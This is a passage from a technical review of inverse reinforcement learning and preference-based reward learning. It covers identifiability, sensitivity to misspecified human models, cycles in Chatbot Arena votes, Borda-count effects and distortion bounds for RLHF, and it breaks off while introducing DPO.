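At a discount of 0.99, taking the payoff now is better by 0.01 under both reward functions, so an optimal person behaves the same under either, as does a Boltzmann-rational one. The two functions differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 99 in the starting state and 100 in the waiting state. At 0.9, taking the payoff now is still better under the true reward, but waiting is better under the learned reward, as it is at any discount below about 0.9899. This happens because shaping moves a large amount of reward from one step to another, and the amounts cancel only at the discount used to calculate them.

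Skalse and Abate use an environment of this shape to explain their theorem on discounts. If the new discount differs at all from the old one, and the agent's action affects what happens next in at least one state, both diameters are again 1. Without such a state, the agent never has to choose between an earlier reward and a later one.

These theorems show that a disastrous reward function fits the data, which doesn't mean that a learner would return it. Skalse and Abate consider ruling such functions out in advance. If only one transition can carry a reward, for example, potential shaping is impossible and the theorem on discounts no longer applies. This helps only if the true reward really has that form. Forbidding rewards that depend on the next state helps less than one might expect. It rules out S′-redistribution on its own, but one can still combine it with shaping to get

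R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s)

The average in this formula depends on the old dynamics, so the new term no longer cancels when the dynamics change.

### Data from several environments

Changes of environment are also a source of information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied maximum causal entropy behaviour, with weight λ on the bonus for randomness. They show that a policy π is consistent with exactly these rewards:

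R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

Here v is the person's value function, which can be any function of the state. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 128 entries. The policy fixes 96 of them and leaves 32 free, one for each state. Behaviour shows how much the person values an action in total, but not how that value is split between the immediate reward and what follows.

Watching the same person under a second discount can separate the two. In the now-or-later choice, let x be the reward for taking the payoff now, y the reward for the step of waiting, and z the later payoff. If β (or 1/λ) is 1, the log odds of taking the payoff now are x − y − γz. The true reward produces log odds of 0.01 at a discount of 0.99 and 0.1 at 0.9:

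x − y − 0.99z = 0.01
x − y − 0.9z = 0.1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives z = 1, so x − y = 1. This rules out the payoff of −99. Only a constant added to both x and y remains undetermined, and the agent receives it whichever option it chooses.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that data from two environments with different discounts or dynamics identify the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough in how actions affect later states. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one.

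The two environments must also differ enough for the calculation to be stable. With discounts of 0.99 and 0.9, an error of 0.01 in one of the measured log odds shifts the estimate of z by about 0.11. With discounts of 0.99 and 0.98, the same error shifts it by 1, as much as the payoff itself. Measuring log odds near zero to within 0.01 takes about 40,000 observed choices. This error disappears with unlimited data but may remain in a real dataset.

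The reward must also stay the same while the environment changes, which is harder to satisfy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes the data come from several experts who share one reward function but have different dynamics and discounts. However, two people who discount differently may well have different reward functions too. Cao and colleagues also define rewards over states and actions only. If people care about where an action leads, its average reward changes with the dynamics, so the two environments no longer share a reward function over states and actions.

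Cao and colleagues show that the way a person's behaviour changes as a deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant, even in a single environment, if the reward does not change over time and the final payoff is known. The person must also be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and the available actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

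Without such data, an algorithm has to choose among the remaining candidate reward functions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing methods into three types. Best-case methods pick any candidate, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Worst-case methods pick the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under some weighting of the candidates.

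Best-case methods usually have a built-in preference, such as for small rewards. In the now-or-later example, the rewards with the smallest sum of squares that fit the behaviour at a discount of 0.99 are about 0.003 for taking the payoff now and −0.003 for each of the two steps of the later route. Under these rewards, taking the payoff now is better at every discount, which is correct. But an agent using them to choose between the later payoff and nothing would choose nothing, although the true payoff is 1. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods make a similar hidden choice by treating the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the person is short-sighted.

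Worst-case methods must limit how large rewards can be, because otherwise every policy's possible loss is infinite. Lazzati and Metelli object that it is unclear what bias the limit introduces, that the calculation is generally hard, and that the resulting policy may be too cautious.

They prefer averaging. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. They derive a formula for the average reward, which they call the reward centroid, and an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations alone.

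The result depends on how the reward functions are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all reward functions with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies over others before any data arrive. Suppose a person can leave at once or go on to a room with two further options. Under random rewards, going on is the better choice more than half the time, because the person can then take the better option. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose weights that make every policy equally likely in advance.

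This removes the bias about what the demonstrator will do, but it is still an assumption about what people want, and averaging can't supply information the data lack. Suppose a person who never errs always picks A over B and C. An average that treats B and C alike gives them the same reward, so if A becomes unavailable, the agent is as likely to choose the worse of the two as the better.

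## How far off is the learned reward when the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong?

Most of the results so far assume that the learner has the right model of the person it observes, but nobody has such a model. The standard models leave out many known biases, and data generated with them differ detectably from data from real people. According to Skalse and Abate, misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate human model leads to a mostly accurate reward function, but it may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

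### Two definitions of robustness

Let f be the learner's human model and g the process that really turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin by choosing what the learned reward has to get right, either the optimal policies or the whole policy order. Two reward functions belong to the same class if they agree on it. The model f is then robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

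1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are in the same class.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are in the same class.
3. Any behaviour that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward function.

The first condition matters most. It requires any reward function R₁ that a learner using f might settle on to agree with the person's true reward, R₂. The second condition requires the learner to succeed when its model is correct. The third ensures that some reward function always fits, and the fourth ensures that the model is wrong.

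This definition does not distinguish a tiny error from a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore replace "in the same class" with "at most ε apart", usually measured in STARC distance. When this weaker condition holds, they call f ε-robust to misspecification with g.

For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, they prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when

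g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R

where t is some function that moves no reward function by more than ε. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different goals.

### What the standard models tolerate

Suppose the true rewards for three options are (2, 1, 0) and the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, but the learner assumes β = 1. The learner will infer rewards of (4, 2, 0), up to an additive constant. Doubling the rewards doesn't change the policy order, so the mistake is harmless. This holds even if β depends on the person's reward function, as it would if people with more at stake chose more carefully. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model preserves the correct policy order under this kind of error and no other. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy model for errors in the weight it puts on randomness.

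β must not vary from one situation to another, however. Suppose a person makes one choice in a kitchen and one in a workshop, and in both places the right option is worth 1 more than the wrong one. The person is careless in the kitchen (β = 0.5) and careful in the workshop (β = 2). A learner that assumes β = 1 will infer differences of 0.5 and 2, so it will treat a mistake in the workshop as four times as bad as one in the kitchen. It still identifies the right option in both places.

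If the learned reward only has to give the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for a much wider class of behaviour. The person must take every action with some positive probability, and in every state they must take the actions with the highest Q* most often. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model recovers the correct optimal policies for everyone in this class, and that it has no such guarantee for any process outside it. For example, someone with rewards (2, 1, 0) might pick A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. The learner would infer rewards of about (2.9, 0, 0), which correctly puts A first but wrongly makes B and C equal.

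The class leaves out anyone whose most common action is a mistake. It also leaves out people who maximise causal entropy, such as the traveller who usually takes the slower direct train because a mistake on the faster route would have serious consequences. A learner using the Boltzmann model would infer that the direct train is the better choice even for an agent that never makes mistakes.

The model of perfect optimality assumes that the actions a person takes are exactly the optimal ones. If the two sets differ at all, the learner gets the optimal policies wrong. For example, if a person always takes the same one of two equally good options, the learner wrongly infers that the other is not optimal.

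### A slightly wrong discount or slightly wrong dynamics

In 2023 Skalse and Abate also proved that none of the three models guarantees the correct optimal policies if the learner has the wrong discount factor or dynamics. They presumed that nearly correct ones would still give a nearly correct ordering of policies.

Their 2024 theorems show there is no such guarantee. If the learner's discount differs from the person's by any amount, and actions make a difference in at least one state, then no bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance holds for all reward functions. The same is true of any error in the dynamics. A learner that ignored the data and returned a reward of zero everywhere would get a distance of 0.5, unless all policies are equally good under the true reward.

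The figure of 0.5 follows from the results on changing environments. Suppose the person's discount is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98. Among the reward functions that fit the behaviour at 0.98, some pairs rank policies in almost opposite ways at 0.99, so their distance is close to 1, and at least one of them must be about 0.5 or more from the truth. If we instead measure distance at 0.98, two people with almost opposite goals can behave identically. The learner has to give the same answer for both, so it is far off for at least one. Potential shaping causes this failure, as it did in the now-or-later choice, and S′-redistribution causes it when the dynamics are wrong.

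These theorems apply to every human model in which potential shaping or S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged. Skalse and Abate expect nearly all sensible models to meet this condition, so adding psychological detail wouldn't remove the problem by itself. The discount is also hard to get exactly right, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

### Why small disturbances can reverse the learned reward

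A human model can also be wrong in ways that no single parameter describes. One might hope that the learned reward is nearly right as long as people always behave almost as the model predicts.

Suppose a person chooses between two actions with rewards of 0.01 and −0.01. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that they will choose the better action 50.5% of the time. Suppose also that the better action is on the left and the person slightly favours whatever is on the right, so they choose the better action only 49.5% of the time. The model predicts exactly this rate when the two rewards are swapped, so the learner will infer the opposite of the true reward, which is the maximum distance of 1 from it. More data would not correct the error, because the new choices would show the same habit.

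Skalse and Abate prove that a human model keeps the error within ε under every disturbance of size δ if and only if reward functions more than ε apart always produce behaviour more than δ apart. They also show that no continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. Continuous models fail because, as in the example, shrinking a reward function and its negative towards zero makes the policies they produce almost identical.

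A person with rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 hardly cares which action they get. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards this close to zero are unlikely, but show that requiring reward functions to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem. The rewards (100.01, 99.99) and (99.99, 100.01) are large, yet they produce the same choice rates as before. Requiring a minimum difference between the actions' rewards would help. If one action is always better by at least 1, a person with β = 1 picks it at least 73% of the time, so a disturbance of one percentage point can't hide which action is better.

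The theorem therefore matters most where people seem nearly indifferent, which can happen even when a lot is at stake. A very inattentive person with β = 0.001 and rewards of 10 and −10 would also choose the better action only 50.5% of the time.

### People who change their minds

All three standard models use a fixed discount factor, known as exponential discounting. Experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate illustrate a possible consequence with a gym example in which k = 1. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is always worth 0.

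- Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home.
- After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. With any other kind, the reward function alone doesn't determine what the person will do. Someone who doesn't foresee the change of mind will buy the membership and then go home instead of exercising, someone who foresees it will never buy, and someone who can stick to a plan will buy and exercise. A human model therefore has to include an assumption about whether the person foresees the change and whether they can stick to a plan.

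Suppose the learner observes the person who buys a membership and goes home, and assumes that they discount exponentially. If going home is worth the same with or without a membership, the learner must infer that the person likes buying memberships. An agent that optimised this reward would keep buying them and never exercise. Even with a correct model of the person's discounting, the learner generally can't identify the best policy, and a slightly wrong model can again lead to very large errors.

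### A bound under stronger assumptions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. In their setting, a list of parameters θ describes the reward function, and the learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the learned and true parameters, and error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one. This divergence is zero only if the two policies agree.

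Hong and colleagues first prove that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the learned reward. For any dataset with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, they can construct a person whose policy is as close as one likes to the assumed one, and whose most likely action in each recorded state is the recorded one, but for whom the squared error is more than half its largest possible value. They do this by making the person much more likely to act within tiny intervals around the recorded actions, and they consider such a person contrived. The intervals also have to shrink as the dataset grows, so the theorem applies to a fixed dataset, not to the limit of unlimited data.

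Their positive theorem requires both the real and the assumed policy to be strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. The average error then satisfies

E‖θ_learned − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the KL divergence at the true parameters, averaged over the states the person visits. As the human model improves, this limit on the error falls to zero. Because the error is squared, halving the limit on the distance itself means cutting D to a quarter.

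Hong and colleagues illustrate log-concavity with a choice between ice cream flavours. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. Their counterexample is a 3 × 3 grid where going up from the centre is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

For a wrong discount, they prove that D is at most

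2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

This bound is proportional to the error in the discount, but the constant is very large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discounts near 0.99, the assumed and true discounts would have to agree to within about a millionth to bring the bound below 0.1. The corresponding bound for wrong dynamics also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

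In experiments, the inferred rewards were much more accurate than these bounds guarantee. In three 8 × 4 grids, the agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of unintended moves, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred value. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from simulated players who either misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

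Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's human model from near-optimal play towards the imitated policy, the error in the inferred position fell. This is evidence that the pattern isn't limited to simulated biases, but in every experiment the reward had only one unknown number.

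### Options the person never considered

The person's most common choice may also be a mistake because they overlooked something better. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger pack. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

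Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four 20 × 20 grids containing lava. The learner knew that reaching the goal was worth 2, but had to infer the rewards for touching lava and for each step taken. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those they had considered, and the learner interpreted that choice as if they had considered a different set of routes. Regret is how much less true reward the learner earned than one that knew the right set. The researchers ran 24 trials of each kind.

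| Routes the learner assumes | Did the person consider the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to what the agent did. A negative value means the mistake happened to help. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret averages exactly zero if the person would choose the same route from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair in reverse order.

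The last row had the highest mean because of a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In these cases, the person had only poor routes to choose from and picked the least bad, while almost every route in the learner's set was better. The learner then inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should err towards assuming too many options, which makes this outcome less likely, although the peanut shopper shows that assuming too many can also mislead.

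Most of these sets were random, unlike real oversights. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues used a more natural bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The person therefore overlooked a better route that stayed clear of the lava without reaching the goal. The regret was 0.666. Each trial used a single demonstration, but repeating it would only have made the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

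### Biases that help when the learner knows about them

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, separated the effect of a demonstrator's bias from the effect of the learner not knowing about it. They simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, each at several strengths. The main test used 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

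When the learner knew the demonstrator's exact bias, every type of bias except loss aversion, at its most helpful strength, led to better inference than perfect rationality did. Biased people often reveal differences in their goals that rational people don't. In a driving simulation, the learner had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had by watching the driver merge into a lane between two other cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the learner could infer almost nothing from their behaviour. Among drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. When drivers planned three steps ahead, the learner's uncertainty fell by half.

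When the learner wrongly assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, it could end up with less accurate beliefs about the reward than it started with. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. A learner using the Boltzmann model will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

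An approximately correct model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that was given the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Even a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did better than one that did not model short-sightedness.

### What separates the optimistic results from the pessimistic ones

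The finding that a roughly correct discount is often good enough seems to contradict the theorem that any error in the discount can be disastrous. The two results differ mainly in how many reward functions the learner can choose from.

Suppose a person can take a payoff of 1 now or an unknown payoff one step later. The person discounts at 0.99 per step, but the learner assumes 0.98. If the later payoff is the only unknown, the learner overestimates it by about 1%. If the payoff comes 100 steps later, the learner overestimates it by a factor of about 2.8, a serious but limited error. If the learner can give any reward to any step, potential shaping becomes possible and the error has no useful limit. Hong and colleagues left one number unknown and Chan and colleagues allowed 64 candidates, while the theorems of Skalse and Abate on discounts and dynamics allow every reward function.

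Strong log-concavity has a similar effect. Take two parameter values a distance D apart, which lead to policies π₁ and π₂. At the value halfway between them, the condition makes each action's probability at least e^(cD²/8) times √(π₁π₂), the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends. Probabilities add up to 1, so in every state

Σ √(π₁(a) · π₂(a)) ≤ e^(−cD²/8), summing over actions a

The left side equals 1 when the two policies are identical and falls as they diverge, so the condition requires parameters that are far apart to produce clearly different behaviour. This requirement closely resembles the separation that Skalse and Abate prove necessary for withstanding disturbances, and it also rules out a tie for the best fit. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave the condition largely unexamined and that real problems rarely have a unique best fit. Hong and colleagues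 concede that relying on the bound where the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters, which doesn't show whether the learned reward ranks policies correctly. In their grids, if the goal and the waypoint were nearly equal in value, a small error in the goal's value could change whether the agent should go to the goal or stop at the waypoint. STARC distance has the opposite bias, since it counts a reversed preference as a complete failure however little the person cares about the difference.

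Restricting the learner to a short list of candidate rewards limits the damage from a human model that is nearly right, but not from one that misses a strong bias. Chan and colleagues' learner had only 64 reward functions to choose from, and with the wrong human model it could still do worse than it would have with no data.

Even this protection depends on choosing the restriction well. Suppose a human model is robust for a limited set of reward functions, such as those that reward only a few events, and the learner always picks from that set when it can. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward belongs to the set with 95% probability, the learned reward is acceptable with at least that probability. If the true reward lies outside the set, the guarantee does not apply, and the set may not contain any reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

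## What does the learner converge to when no reward fits people's comparisons?

When no reward function fits the data, most methods return the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that such an estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when every candidate is wrong.

The limit is the candidate closest to the data in KL divergence. Suppose people prefer the first item of a pair with probability q, and a candidate reward function predicts p. The divergence for that pair is

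q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This divergence is zero if p = q and grows as the prediction gets worse. Lecture notes from Stanford derive that, with unlimited data, the average log-probability a candidate assigns to people's choices equals a constant, the same for every candidate, minus its average divergence. So the candidate that makes the choices most probable also has the smallest average divergence. Statisticians call it the pseudo-true parameter. It is the best candidate for predicting choices but may not be the best for ranking policies.

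More data makes the learner surer of this limit. Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the closest candidates. Suppose a learner compares two wrong reward functions, one with an average divergence 0.01 lower than the other's. After 1,000 comparisons, the odds will typically have shifted in its favour by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph, notes that estimates often scatter around the wrong limit in the usual bell curve, so their spread doesn't reveal the error. White showed that the standard significance tests are invalid when no candidate fits, but also derived tests that can detect the misfit. These tests can't detect a wrong reward function that fits perfectly, as in the thermometer example.

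### The cycle condition

Write ℓ_AB for the log odds that people prefer A to B, which the Bradley–Terry model equates with the difference in their rewards. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that some reward function fits a connected set of comparisons if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle, such as

ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0

If a reward function fits, the log odds around any cycle sum to zero, because each item's reward is added once and subtracted once. Conversely, if the log odds around every cycle sum to zero, we can set A's reward to 0 and find any other item's reward by adding up the log odds along any path between them, since all paths give the same total.

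The condition is hard to meet. Ten answers to a prompt form 45 pairs, but their ten rewards have only nine independent differences, so nine suitably chosen log odds determine what the other 36 must be.

When no reward fits people's comparisons, the rewards the learner converges to depend on how often each pair appears in the data. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, the learner converges to the same reward for all three items. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, and 10% are between each of the other two pairs, A's reward ends up 0.68 above B's and 0.34 above C's, even though most people prefer C to A. If a different pair were compared most often, a different item would come first.

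Xing also derives an approximate formula for preferences that are close to even. The divergence for a pair is then about an eighth of the squared error in its log odds, so the learner chooses the rewards r that minimise

Σ ρ_ij · (ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j))²

where ρ_ij is the share of comparisons between items i and j. This is a weighted least-squares projection. It keeps the part of the log odds that a reward function can express and discards the part that runs in cycles.

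### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Discarding the cycles can change the ranking. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but people notice some differences more easily than others. The log odds for each pair are the true difference multiplied by the attention it gets. If every pair got the same attention, the fit would only rescale the true values. Here attention is ε for A and B, ε/2 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C, where ε is a small positive number. The log odds are therefore

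ℓ_AB = ε, ℓ_AC = ε, ℓ_BC = 5ε

Most people choose correctly in every pair, but the log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. No reward function fits. Suppose the three pairs are equally common, and set C's reward to 0. The sum of squares to minimise is

(r_A − r_B − ε)² + (r_A − ε)² + (r_B − 5ε)²

Setting its derivatives to zero gives two equations:

2r_A − r_B = 2ε
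2r_B − r_A = 4ε

The solution is r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3, so the learner ranks B first. These are the learned rewards (8, 10, 0) used earlier, apart from scale, and their STARC distance from the true rewards is about 0.35.

The reversal also occurs without the approximation. With ε = 0.4, the exact limiting rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | True difference | People who choose correctly | Share predicted by the fit |
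|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

B's easy wins over C raise its reward, while A's narrow wins over C keep A's reward down. The best-fitting rewards get each pair's win rate wrong by about 13 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the order of A and B. If half of the comparisons were between A and B, a quarter between A and C, and a quarter between B and C, the learner would rank A first.

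Comparisons can satisfy the cycle condition and still produce a wrong reward function. Suppose people give every pair equal attention but favor familiar formats, so that each answer gets a bonus for its format. The bonuses cancel around every cycle, so some reward function fits the comparisons perfectly. That function adds the bonuses to the true values, so it ranks a worse answer above a better one whenever the worse answer's bonus is larger by more than the difference in their true values.

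### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and choose the better answer. The data contained 57,477 votes on pairs drawn from 64 models. Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

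Random variation in votes produces some cycles even if a reward function fits perfectly, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. Cycles accounted for 2.5% of the squared log odds on average in the simulations, and for more than 3.5% in only one in twenty. In the real votes, they accounted for 4.2% (p = 0.008).

These votes are good evidence that no single score per model fits exactly, but the misfit is small. After a correction for sampling noise, the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit that an evenly split vote carries. A misfit of this size would mainly affect the order of models with nearly equal scores. The evidence is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side, which raises the p-value to 0.06. Also including pairs with fewer votes makes the misfit statistically insignificant.

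The votes also don't show that uneven attention is the cause. The estimated excess was largest for coding questions, where answers are hard to evaluate, but the data for single subjects were too sparse for a firm conclusion. As Xing acknowledges, pooling votes from different people and questions can create cycles too. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

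### What the fit does with disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies comparisons that depend on hidden context, which is anything the learner can't see, such as who is judging or which criterion they are using. It proves that if every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their Borda count, which is the probability that people prefer the item to a randomly chosen alternative.

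*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof based on the fact that, at the best fit, an item's predicted and actual win rates, averaged over its opponents, must be equal. Otherwise, raising or lowering the item's reward would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so an item that wins more often must have a higher reward. In Xing's example with ε = 0.4, B wins 64% of its comparisons, A 60% and C 26%, which is the order the learner found.

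An item's Borda count depends on its opponents, so it can change when somebody adds a reworded copy of an existing answer. Suppose the pool in Xing's example also contains a near-copy of B, and people choose between the two versions at random. B's average falls to 59.4% because it wins only half of its contests with the copy. A's average stays at 59.9%, so A now comes first. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the learned rewards can depend on how many versions of each answer the sample includes. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers then have to decide how to measure similarity.

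The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 point, 40% prefer B by 3 points, and everyone always picks what they prefer. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the fitted reward puts it ahead. On average, however, people are better off with B:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. So RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

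Noise in people's choices can reveal some of the missing information. If everyone in the 60/40 example chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, those who prefer A by 1 point would pick A 73% of the time, and those who prefer B by 3 points would pick B 95% of the time. B would then win 54% of comparisons. But if people were twice as sensitive to differences in value, A would win 53%. Strong preferences have less influence as choices become more predictable, because the probability of choosing an item can't exceed 100%.

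The fit does rank items by average utility if disagreement affects them all in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases where people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every item, apart from some unusual distributions. They also prove that no deterministic method can recover this ranking in general, even from unlimited comparisons. For example, if people always pick what they prefer, multiplying or dividing the minority's 3 points by ten leaves every choice unchanged.

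Combining two criteria in one dataset has similar effects. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which some people chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the 25.1% rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Some hidden context can therefore be detected from the comparisons, even though they don't settle how to weigh one criterion against the other.

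### How much average utility people can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can be. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, where β sets how sensitive choices are to utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

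If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The formula is close to β/2 when β is large. If people choose an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the formula gives 2.34. People may then get only 43% of the utility they could have had.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons are all evenly split. With β = 4.6, suppose 19% of people value one option at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value that option at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so every pair splits 50–50. The special option has an average utility of about 0.19, against 0.08 for the rest, but the data don't identify it. With many options, any method is likely to pick a worse one.

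RLHF's distortion is higher than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, the distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or about 5.5 for β = 4.6. For large β it is at least about β, twice the minimum. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons are between a or b and a third answer, c, which the starting policy almost never gives. A small minority loves b, so b beats c slightly more often than a does, although a has a much higher average utility. The learned reward therefore ranks b above a. It ranks c higher still, but the limit prevents the policy from moving far enough to give c often, so it moves to b.

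This exponential result requires the comparisons to come from a distribution very different from that of the starting policy's own answers. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match, as they roughly do when developers collect comparisons of the model's own answers. The minimum of 2.34 also depends on how few comparisons developers collect from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that in some models of preference, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish an indifferent population from a sharply divided one.

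### Learners that can't represent the true reward

The learned reward may also fail to fit people's comparisons because the learner can represent only some reward functions. This error can occur even when people agree with each other and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, the best-fitting weights can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. The same weights determine every score, so getting that pair wrong may improve predictions for more common pairs.

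Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, has this problem. It skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons, treating

β · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

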